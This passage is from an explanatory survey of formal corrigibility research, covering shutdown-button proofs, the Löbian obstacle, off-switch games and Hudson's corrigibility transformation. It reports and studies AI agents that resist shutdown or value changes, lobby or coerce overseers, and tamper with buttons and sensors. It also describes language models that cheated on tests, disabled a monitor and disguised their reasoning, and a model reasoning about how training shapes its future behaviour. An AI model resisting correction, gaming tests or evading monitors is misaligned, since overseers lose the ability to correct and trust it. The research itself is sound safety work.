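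This affects Holtman's suggestion that an agent could forecast some futures only coarsely, both to save computing power and because a very detailed forecast of people suffering might itself be a kind of cruelty. He expects the safety layer to work regardless. But he means futures that the agent would never bring about, and the first term of f_c is the value of such a future, in which the agent ignores the button. If the agent forecasts that future coarsely and others in detail, the mismatch of 200 and 204 could result.

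For a learning agent, the theorem compares two agents with the same beliefs. Before the press, the agent with R does whatever an R'_N agent with the same p_L would do, including any mistakes. If both are wrongly certain that their wiring is safe, they take the same action and may lose their reward functions in the same way.

Errors in the forecasts can also do harm unrelated to the button. An agent that picks the most promising of many plans tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose a familiar plan is worth exactly 100 and the agent also considers 1,000 strange plans, each really worth 90, with independent forecasting errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking strange plan will seem worth about 122, so the agent chooses it and gets 90. Holtman therefore says that any powerful agent with an imperfect model needs a way to estimate how uncertain each forecast is and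 mark down the uncertain ones. The safety layer doesn't do this, since f_c and g_c rely on the same forecasts as everything else.

His agent also ignores ordinary risk. It would accept a bet that either quadruples car production or ends it, if the chance of winning were even slightly above 25%. He notes that most people would not, and expects designers could build a more cautious agent and prove it corrigible too.

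### When an agent must prove that its successor is safe

In Holtman's model, the agent knows what any successor will do, because the formula for V already contains the successor's choice. An agent inside the world would have to work this out by reasoning about another program, possibly one that reasons as well as it does. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve a successor only if they can prove it safe. The paper calls an agent *tiling* if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

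Proof is a demanding standard. A participant in one of the online discussions that followed defended it by arguing that a mind planning a billion changes to itself could reach the necessary confidence in most of them only through formally verified proofs. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* defines trust in this setting as being able to prove formally that the conclusions of every later agent will be true. The difficulty with this is called the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe in T, a formal theory strong enough for arithmetic. A is considering whether to build agent B, which would follow the same rule with the same theory.

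1. Building B is itself an action, so A has to prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can't go through B's actions one by one, because B will face situations that A hasn't foreseen. A knows only B's rule, which is that B acts only when T proves the action safe.
3. A therefore has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
4. For that, A needs to prove in T the principle "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ can be any statement that one of B's actions is safe.
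5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a statement φ only if T also proves φ itself.
6. If T proved the principle for every such φ, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

So A can't approve B, although B is exactly as careful as A.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Adding the assumption that φ is false gives an enlarged theory, which proves that T does not prove φ. The enlarged theory is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

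Establishing that B won't act without a proof of safety in T gets A only to the third step, where the difficulty begins, though one commenter suggested it would be enough. The obstacle stops an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself, so it is more serious than another critic thought. That critic expected a demand for proof to exclude only changes that are safe but not provably safe, and considered this a small loss. A could approve a successor with a weaker theory if A can prove in T that the weaker theory proves only true statements, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded them as only a partial solution.

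Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs into this problem when it considers replacing its proof searcher and the case for doing so depends on the new searcher's proofs being true. Holtman's agent doesn't, because it compares expected utilities without proving anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with the 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions without having proved the general principle in the fourth step. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything.

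### Small errors that grow

An agent that relies on confidence instead of proof will sometimes be wrong. Everitt and colleagues showed that if a realistic agent always takes the best action, self-modification does no harm as judged by its original utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to examine what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect.

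They call an agent an *ε-optimiser* if the expected utility of its choice is at most ε below the best available. Suppose this is true of a self-modifying agent at the start. By step t, its later versions may act worse than the original would have, and Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss from then on is at most

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The first figure comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, and the agent can overlook anything that counts for less than ε. The later a loss begins, the larger it can be and still be overlooked. The second figure is the most utility anyone can get.

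With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, the limit rises like this:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 10 |

An agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices are always within ε = 0.1 of the best, never has more than 0.1 to lose at any step. A self-modifying agent can get worse over time, and heavier discounting speeds this up. It could lose everything by step 6 with a discount factor of 0.5, but not until about step 690 with a factor of 0.99.

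These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the limit, but they stress that not every imperfect agent will do so badly. The limit is also an average over what the agent may observe. In a variant of their example, the agent installs a successor that acts as badly as possible after one particular first observation, which has a 1% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the agent loses 9 of the possible 10, but the average loss is 0.09, within the permitted 0.1.

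They also examined three kinds of imperfect knowledge in agents that choose optimally given what they know. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step can lose up to 0.2 out of 10, and one whose beliefs are off by 0.01 can lose up to about 1.65. An agent that discounts the future too heavily can lose far more. With a discount factor of 0.9, it prefers seven steps of full reward followed by nothing to seven steps of nothing followed by full reward forever. If the right discount factor is 0.99, the first future is worth about 7 and the second about 93. But none of these losses grows through self-modification, because the agent judges each successor by its own slightly wrong standard and never installs one that is worse by that standard.

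So bad choices are more dangerous than bad information in this setting. The model is harsh, though, because nobody can correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues consider their result a reason to do more work on corrigibility. They also doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would help the agent, since its reasoning about its errors could contain the same errors.

This result bears directly on Holtman's proof, which assumes an agent that always finds the best action. In the endless car factory, losing all production would reduce the agent's utility by 200. If the loss begins 51 steps from now, it counts for only 200 × 0.9⁵¹ ≈ 0.93, which is less than half a petrol car. The safety layer is easier to lose than production, because the agent valued the correction term at only about 9.4 when the Bribal Cat offered to buy it. An agent whose choices can fall short of the best by the value of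 five petrol cars might therefore drop the term without a bribe. People would lose much of their control over the factory, but the agent could still count as nearly perfect because ε measures only the agent's own utility.

### The argument over the abstract

In 2021, Holtman published a survey of the meanings of corrigibility on the Alignment Forum. He linked to his own paper, which he said gave a design that provably meets more of the 2015 requirements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped set those requirements, commented that he hadn't looked at the paper yet but would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about when AI agents seek power, agreed after reading about six pages.

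Turner picked out Holtman's statement that he constructs a safety layer for "utility maximizing AGI agents" and proves it correct. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.) Turner wrote that if this were true, he could supply AIXI, a utility function and a description of an environment, and the method would guarantee an agent that did something useful and never resisted deactivation. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, too demanding for any real computer to run. Turner would have called such a result an absolute breakthrough, but he didn't know how to begin defining the property it would have to guarantee, let alone prove it in the same paper.

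Holtman replied that his critics had utopian expectations. He wrote that proofs depend on boundary conditions, and that his abstract mentions an important one, that the universe must be non-hostile. He argued that nobody can offer perfect safety when people are fallible, some processes can't be stopped, and agents see only part of the world. He added that AIXI can make prediction mistakes that his agent by definition can't, and that these can make the safety layer less effective.

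Holtman is right about proofs, and Turner and Yudkowsky did judge the paper before reading most of it. But the abstract describes a layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents and gives only the one boundary. It omits the assumptions that the agent forecasts perfectly and sees the whole world, neither of which is true of AIXI. Holtman's answer therefore concedes that the proof does not cover Turner's test case, though a reader relying on the abstract would have expected it to.

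Turner then offered a weaker reading, that the layer significantly increases the probability that agents will not resist correction. Holtman agreed that this was what he had meant. This claim is reasonable, but the theorem contains no such probability. Neither man estimated it, which would require estimating how likely the conditions are to hold, at least approximately, for a particular machine in a particular place, and what happens if they don't.

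### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Turner also complained that Holtman calls an agent corrigible when he means that it satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. In his own work, Turner writes "POWER" for the quantity in his theorems and "power" for the ordinary idea, and argues separately that the first is a fair stand-in for the second. Holtman thought this convention departed too far from normal mathematical writing, where authors often give an everyday word a technical meaning. He had assumed that researchers in the field would connect "corrigibility" with the list from 2015. Late in 2019 he found that they used the word in many different ways, and has since tried to avoid it in technical papers.

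Turner's underlying point is sound, though capital letters would not have settled much. Holtman's later work supports the point with a 2020 description of an agent that provably meets all six requirements and still lobbies to delay an attack on its factory. Nobody would call that agent corrigible in the ordinary sense. Soares and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility, since they presented their requirements as a start rather than a full definition.

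Turner suspected that no list of incentives would be enough. He was interested in an agent that understands it may be flawed in ways it can't repair, and therefore defers to people. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar, which he compared to humility or philosophical uncertainty. Holtman answered that he wouldn't know how to begin formalising that either, and had worked on indifference because he could formalise it. This is a fair reason to choose a research problem, but it leaves open whether indifference is the property people need.

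### A press or a falling rock

Turner also objected about the sensors, writing that nobody knows how to reliably pick out things in an agent's model of the world and that the paper should say so. Holtman called this deeply misleading, because engineers routinely connect simple signals such as stop buttons to AI systems. Turner then asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could tell whether a person had pressed the button or a rock had fallen on it.

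Holtman's agent stops whenever its button is pressed, whether by a person or a rock. He doesn't trust a learned system to tell the two apart in every future emergency, and he prefers the inconvenience of an accidental stop. This is a good approach for a stop button, because a factory halted for an afternoon by a rock loses some production, while an agent allowed to decide whether a press was genuine could justify ignoring one. The approach is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, and Holtman acknowledges in his survey that an agent might be safer if it resisted accidental presses a little.

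Turner's objection extended beyond the button. He recalled someone saying in 2019 that if researchers could build a machine that maximised real paperclips, and didn't just tamper with its own measurements, they would have resolved most of their confusion about aligning AI. Holtman can set this problem aside for R_N, because the layer exists to let people step in when the baseline turns out to be faulty. But R_S and the protection term g_c also use sensors. An agent that could fool the car counter could respond to a press by building dummy electric cars, and could let the real electric line decay without a penalty, since the dummies would keep the expected reward under R_S above the threshold. The layer therefore needs reliable sensors for everything that R_S rewards, as well as for the button.

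### Familiar environments and residual risk

For agents with learned models that nobody can inspect, Holtman recommended testing in the conditions where the agents will work and then making sure those conditions don't change. Turner answered that people might not survive the tests, and asked whether keeping conditions the same meant "pausing the world forever".

Holtman gave the example of an AI that runs a paperclip factory. Its owners confine the agent to the factory and keep out reckless people and radically new technology. They use physical barriers, automatic interlocks, overseers who have a kill switch and are willing to use it, and penalty terms that make the agent less inclined to leave. These are ordinary engineering measures for a confined machine. But the safety layer is for agents that can acquire new ways to act on the world, because an emergency switch is enough for simpler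 ones. An agent that can lobby a whole society changes its surroundings by doing its job, so testing in familiar conditions works less well for it than for simpler agents, which need the layer less.

Holtman also advised that, barring massive breakthroughs, people should not build an agent that might rebuild its entire reasoning system and come to describe the world in new terms. That is sensible, but it considerably narrows the claim about "arbitrarily advanced" agents.

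Holtman has worked in safety engineering for physical systems, where people lower risks step by step and never reach zero. If a fence and a safety layer each fail once in 100 emergencies, and fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. But if half of the fence's failures come from something that also defeats the layer, such as an intruder who takes over the whole site, both fail about once in 200. A clever agent or attacker is more likely than a worn part to defeat several protections in the same way. Turner's worry about surviving the tests also applies here, because engineers in other fields learned their failure rates from accidents that left people alive to study them. Still, nobody in the exchange could suggest a way to do more than lower the risk, and the proof helps engineers do that by giving them a list of conditions to check and monitor.

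Turner also doubted that real systems would maximise an explicit utility function. He expected AI built with present methods to be much messier than AIXI. Holtman told another commenter that his model is more a specification for adding the layer to an agent than a prediction of how agents behave, so the proof covers only machines that people build to fit it. Recent evidence suggests that a messier system can still share one feature of the model: it can reason about changes to its own future behaviour, even though nobody wrote a utility function into it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes tests of a language model that didn't mention training. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely in later models,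 and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The goals it protected seemed to be ones that it thought its developers wanted, but a model could protect bad goals with the same reasoning. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of attempts to work out and satisfy the grading during training. The finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a fixed utility function, predicts the effects of training correctly or consistently picks the best action, all of which Holtman's proof requires. It also doesn't show that the model contains a separate reward function to which a designer could add f_c.

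## What later proofs guarantee, and under which conditions

Holtman's safety layer depends on a compensating reward when the button is pressed and on condition C1, that the agent keeps its reward function. Several later designs aim to work without the compensating reward.

### Planning in a world without the button

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) splits the model of an agent into two worlds. The *learning world* is where the agent actually acts and collects observations. The *planning world* is a forecast that the agent's computer builds from those observations at every step and uses to choose an action. Holtman deliberately makes this forecast inaccurate, although designers normally want it to be as accurate as possible.

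In the learning world, the agent is in one of two modes. In "go" mode, it works out the best plan in the planning world and takes that plan's next action in the learning world. Pressing the button puts it in "stop" mode, and it does nothing from then on. The planning world has no modes. People there can press the button, but this doesn't affect how the agent acts afterwards, so a plan gains nothing directly by preventing the press.

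In the endless car factory, this agent values carrying on at 200 and lobbying for a delay at 198, so it doesn't lobby. The correction term f_c gives the same two values, but only by adding 100 when the button is pressed.

Holtman gives no theorem for this agent because the absence of the incentive follows directly from how he builds the planning world. The reward function in that world is fixed, like the "Platonic" functions of simpler models, so the model leaves out utility preservation. Holtman separately discusses how to protect the agent's computer.

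Holtman distinguishes the real agent from the agent in the planning world. Only the agent in the planning world has the goal, and no button stands in its way. The real agent just carries out the actions that the calculation produces. Holtman argues that people confuse the two agents when they object that a clever enough agent will eventually remove the button because it stands in the way of its goal.

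This deals with the direct incentive but leaves indirect ones. Holtman's example is an agent that wants paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. The agent predicts that threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button, because the people in the planning world don't know that their button does nothing. Equipment that reads the button directly would also respond in the planning world, so the incentive from the two-machine example would return.

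Holtman adds two automatic stops. One halts the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The other halts it when the expected utility of its best plan rises above a limit, which would suggest a sudden large gain in power. Suppose honest work is worth 200, successful coercion 1,000 and failed coercion nothing. The agent will try coercion if it estimates its chance of success at more than 20%. With a limit of 500, the automatic stop prevents this only if the estimate is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, people have to notice and press the manual stop button in time. A limit of 250 would shrink that range to between 20% and 25%, but it would also shut down a factory that had honestly become a little over 25% more productive.

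The agent may also damage the button by accident, either because its forecast is wrong or because it is trying random actions to learn. Holtman writes that no known technique provably rules this out.

### When obedience is enough to do good

An agent can stop on command and still do harm, if nobody gives the command. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which human oversight also leaves people better off. For an agent that proposes an action and waits for an answer, Nayebi restates the three conditions like this:

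- *Obedience*: if the human orders a stop, the agent really shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: the human orders a stop whenever, given everything she knows, she should expect the action to turn out worse than a shutdown.
- *Caution*: an immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the expected benefit to people can't be negative. In this simple setting, a vigilant human approves an action only if it is expected to do at least as well as a shutdown, and otherwise she gets the shutdown. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if she had shut the agent down immediately, and caution ensures that an immediate shutdown is worth at least zero.

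Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of gaining 10 and a 50% chance of losing 20, and shutting the agent down is worth 0. An overseer who knows only these odds should refuse the plan, since it loses 5 on average. If the agent truthfully tells her whether the plan will gain or lose, she can approve it only when it will gain, for an average gain of 5. An overseer who approves everything loses 5 on average, however obedient the agent is.

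Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using a similar careless overseer to show that a corrigible agent may not be beneficial. An agent can also be beneficial without being corrigible, for example if it disables its off switch and then does something mildly useful. Caution can fail too, such as when an agent is flying an aeroplane and an immediate shutdown would crash it.

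### Thornley's theorem and the knife edge

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proved when an agent will interfere with its button. In his model, as Thorstad restates it, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways. For instance, its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. He also assumes that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about what follows from tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

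Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Thornley also proves that the more an agent values the distant future, the more it will give up to control the button. In the endless factory without a correction, the agent loses 10 per step after a press. The discounted total is 100 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,000 with a factor of 0.99.

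The first theorem does not apply to an agent that is exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but Thornley objects that a small change in the value of either future can end this indifference. Suppose the futures with and without a press are both worth 200 to the agent. If the agent then finds a way to build one more petrol car, and the method works only if nobody presses the button, the future without a press becomes worth more and the agent has a reason to prevent the press. Holtman's f_c keeps the agent indifferent by recalculating the payment for every state, which accounts for the extra car. However, any mistake in the calculation still gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent the press, as the mismatched forecasts of 200 and 204 did.

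Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers ten steps with 60 cars to ten steps with 50, but it has no preference between either of these and five steps with 40. This lack of preference is different from indifference, which would make all three lives equally good, so the agent couldn't prefer 60 cars to 50. Because the agent doesn't rank lives of different lengths, adding a car to one of them gives it no reason to choose that length.

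In 2026, Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in *gridworlds*, which are simulated worlds made of square tiles. The agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. They were scored on *neutrality*, which is highest when every possible length of game is equally likely, and on *usefulness*, which compares the coins collected with the most an agent could collect in a game of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

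Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this measure of usefulness and still collect less than it could. Suppose a short game has one coin within reach and a long game has 100. A perfectly neutral agent plays the short game half the time and averages 50.5 coins, but its usefulness score is perfect because it always collects every coin available in the game it plays. An ordinary agent would choose the long game every time and collect 100. Part of this loss is intended, since designers don't want agents to extend their own runs by tampering with buttons. But the objection is fair when a longer run is legitimate, such as when a robot needs to recharge its battery.

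Hudson raises a second problem, that such an agent plans as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance of survival is tiny. When it compares long lives with each other, it considers only the cases in which the command fails, however unlikely they are. Holtman's agents have much the same problem.

### Nayebi's five ranked terms

Nayebi, at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent a direct preference for obedience. The setting is a version of the *off-switch game*, in which an agent decides whether to let a human overrule it. In each round, the agent considers an action and can wait for the human to approve or refuse it, disable the switch and act immediately, or switch itself off. The agent can also send messages. Neither the agent nor the human sees the whole state of the world.

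The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of importance:

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for an answer, −1 for acting without one or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Minus any change the agent makes to the probability that the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Minus the average change the agent makes to a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
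| 5. Task | The ordinary reward, between −B and B |

The weights have to be far enough apart that no task reward can make up for breaking a safety rule. If B and the mildest possible impact penalty are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The next table shows this by comparing the worst total for keeping each rule with the best total for breaking it. The second and third rows assume the agent keeps the rules above them.

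| Rule | Worst total if the agent keeps it | Best total if the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | −1 | −2 |
| Tell the truth | 7 | 4 |
| Keep impact low | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, an agent that waits but also lies, has a high impact and fails at its task gets 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly gets −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The best policy therefore always waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact low, and pursues its task only within those limits. Nayebi's Theorem 1 proves this for a single round. The result holds even if the human answers badly, though the agent then carries out whatever she wrongly approves.

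Nayebi's agent can't work unattended because it asks before each action, whereas Holtman's makes cars until someone presses a button. Nayebi's proof also assumes that waiting never damages the switch. Among messages that are true and have a low impact, the agent picks the one that best serves its task, given how the human is likely to respond, so it may select facts to win approval. Nayebi answers that the low-impact term blocks misleading messages that lead to irreversible outcomes, but misleading messages with reversible outcomes could still get through.

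If the mildest impact penalty is much smaller than 1, the weights have to be much further apart. With a penalty of 0.01, the fourth weight would have to be more than 200 times the fifth. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up to a minimum size, or ignoring impacts below a threshold.

### What the agent compares its impact with

The first version of the paper, from 2025, measured impact against the present state of the world, so if someone else was about to change one of the measures, the agent would lose utility for a change it hadn't caused. Nayebi's February 2026 version compares the result with what would happen if the agent did nothing while people and the rest of the world carried on.

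The same version addresses utility preservation by adding a measure of whether the agent's five terms and their weights are still the original ones. Because of the new comparison, the agent loses utility if it stops people from changing its values when they were going to, or gets them to change its values when they weren't. As long as the low-impact term determines the agent's choice, the agent stays neutral about changes to its own values.

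The drawback is that improvements also count as impact. If the switch has already broken and people can't reach it, the agent would lose utility by repairing it, because doing nothing would leave it broken. Soares and colleagues had hoped for an agent that tends to repair its safety measures. Armstrong had pointed out a similar neglect in his indifferent agents.

Nayebi justifies using separate terms by proving that no single reward stream can meet all five 2015 requirements in every environment. The environments in this proof include an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant, and the agent takes it. But the proof assumes that the agent values the new rewards at face value, as the hedonistic chess player did, whereas a realistic agent would judge the change by its old rewards. Nayebi's five terms also add up to a single number in each round, so the weights alone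 wouldn't protect the agent from an action that replaced the whole sum. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that every round's utility stays within fixed bounds.

### Learning errors and longer games

A real agent would have to learn the five terms from data and would sometimes choose badly. Theorem 2 limits the damage in a single round. If the learned utility is never off by more than ε_model, and the agent's policy falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, then

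probability of breaking a safety rule ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C depends on the gaps in the table above. These gaps are 1, 3 and 1, so C is 1 + 1/3 + 1, or about 2.33. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most about 12%.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in *every* possible history. If a learned deference term is off by 1 in a single history out of a million equally likely ones, its mean-squared error is only 0.000001. But with a weight of 7, the total utility in that history is off by 7, and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Larger weights widen the gaps but also magnify any error in the learned terms.

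Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds, and its main condition is very restrictive. Breaking a rule now might lead to better rounds later, so each gap must be larger than anything the later rounds could add. Nayebi bounds that amount by

2 × (sum of the weights, with the fifth multiplied by B) × γ / (1 − γ)

With the factory's discount factor of 0.9, this is 18 times the sum of the weights. No gap can exceed twice that sum, so no choice of weights satisfies the condition.

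Nayebi acknowledges that the discount factor has to be low and gives a best-case limit of 1/3, which comes from raising one weight at a time. But the fourth weight has to stay below the first three, so raising it far enough means raising them as well. When all the conditions hold together, the weights can at best approach the proportions 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, with a negligible fifth weight. All three gaps are then 1 and the sum is 5, so 10γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which limits the discount factor γ to less than 1/11. An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 values a reward three steps away at less than a thousandth of an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi recommends capping the rewards but doesn't show how to do this without shrinking the gaps too.

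Even for a short-sighted agent, the guarantee weakens quickly. The bound on the total probability of a violation includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …

with one term for each round. At a discount factor of 0.05, this factor is 168,421 after five rounds, so the errors have to be minute for the bound to stay below 100%. As with the self-modifying agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, discounting lets a nearly optimal agent fail late. If there are no errors at all, the probability of a violation is zero.

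Theorem 3 gives two further guarantees. The first concerns how much control people have lost, measured from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a violation, the probability that this measure exceeds 0.9 is at most 96%, which is a weak bound. The second guarantee is that people benefit overall. As Nayebi defines the quantities, it applies only if every safe round yields the highest possible task value and there is no error.

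Theorem 3 also covers agents that create other agents, but only under a definition of creation in which the new agent inherits all five terms. An agent that could write arbitrary programs would not fit this definition.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

Nayebi's theorems assume that the five terms stay in place. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites them, no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the altered agent is still safe.

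The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers it correctly for all programs. For any program P, we can build an agent that simulates P, does nothing else while P runs, and breaks a safety rule if P finishes. Determining whether this agent will ever break a rule would also determine whether P finishes, so no procedure can do this correctly for all agents.

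This rules out a universal checker, but people can still verify particular agents. For example, an agent whose program does nothing is plainly safe. Engineers can restrict themselves to designs they know how to check, but an attacker will not.

Nayebi then shows that a check is possible if it covers only a fixed number of steps. The checker runs the agent many times in a simulator and records whether it breaks a rule within that number of steps. It adds random noise so that the result reveals little else about the agent or its users. The agent passes if the share of runs that break a rule, with the noise included, is below a quarter. The running time grows only moderately with the size of the agent and the accuracy required.

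The check can pass unsafe agents. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of breaking a rule within those steps, but an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten would usually pass. The check is reliable when the probability can only be 0 or 1, as when neither the program nor the simulator uses randomness. Designers could lower the threshold and do more runs, but they would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of finding a violation that happens once in a million runs. An attacker could also program the agent to break rules only after the checked steps, or to behave well whenever it recognises the simulator.

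The 2025 version of the paper calls the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility. The 2026 version calls it the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game" and states that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The 2026 description is closer to what the theorems support.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson starts by observing that agents that can't refuse a shutdown request have a reason to prevent the request from arriving. In Hudson's gridworld, an agent has to reach a target and crosses a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the tile. If the agent isn't allowed to refuse, it makes a detour to the button. If it gets a reward for shutting down, it may keep returning to the tile until a request comes.

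Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that each action has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. The agent then has no reason to spend anything on preventing a request.
2. Replace the reward with a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal *if the agent refused updates*, and use this figure for both versions of the action.
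3. Add a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts.

The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent tries to maximize only its next reward. It can still act sensibly over the long term because that reward is a forecast of the whole future. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 32, the discount factor of the original goal is 0.95, the direct route takes five steps and the detour takes nine. The tile requests a shutdown 90% of the time, and the bonus is 8. Treating each route as a single choice gives these values:

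| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.5 | 32.8 |

Accepting on the direct route is the worst choice under the original goal, because the agent usually gets shut down, but it is the best choice under the transformed goal. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

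Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same were it to know that its goal would survive every update sent through the official channels. The main theorem is that the transformation makes any "basic" goal, meaning one indifferent to which goal the agent has, corrigible. Under Hudson's Condition 1, which resembles C3, the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first update request. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better when nothing changes the agent's goal.

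The agent must be able to refuse without consequences, though. Suppose that people forcibly stop half of the agents that refuse a request. Refusing on the direct route is then worth only 13.6, so the direct route with acceptance is worth 21.6 under the transformed goal, less than the 28.2 for the detour. The agent would therefore disable the tile, even though it would accept the request on the direct route and so never be stopped for refusing. Holtman's agent lobbied against an attack on its factory for the same reason. Hudson's formal definition doesn't count disabling the tile as a failure, because the agent would do the same if its goal were certain to survive every official update.

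Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designing the update channels so that disrupting them causes the agent at least a small loss. Holtman gave the same advice about his button. The extension to sub-agents and successors penalizes creating any agent that isn't also corrigible. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

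### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in the gridworld 64 times for each of five designs. With both shutdown tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile issued a request. Standard agents did so in 6% of runs, and agents with a large reward for shutting down did so in 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse never shut down on an official request, and 62.5% of them pressed the button that disables the official tile.

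In a second gridworld, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. In the version with plenty of fruit, the transformed agents accepted about 98% of the updates and the standard agents about 5%. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted 96%, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update.

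In the third experiment, three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) had to write code that passed a set of tests, which was only possible by cheating. The prompt warned them that another model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. Hudson gave them either the plain goal of passing the tests or a description of the transformed goal.

| | Plain goal | Plain goal, told how to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
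|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The drop from 73.4% to 1.0% is large, but the models got the transformed goal from a prompt, not through training. The result shows that they can follow a description of that goal, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns agents that actually maximise it. The models also cheated as often as before, because the transformation keeps the original goal, including its faults. In a summary for ICML 2026, Hudson presents the method as a way to let people fix such faults.

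### Which shutdowns need a guarantee

All these designs aim at an agent that stops whenever people tell it to. Thorstad thinks this goes further than the argument about catastrophic risk requires, and that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. He therefore applies the requirement only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In those cases the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently.

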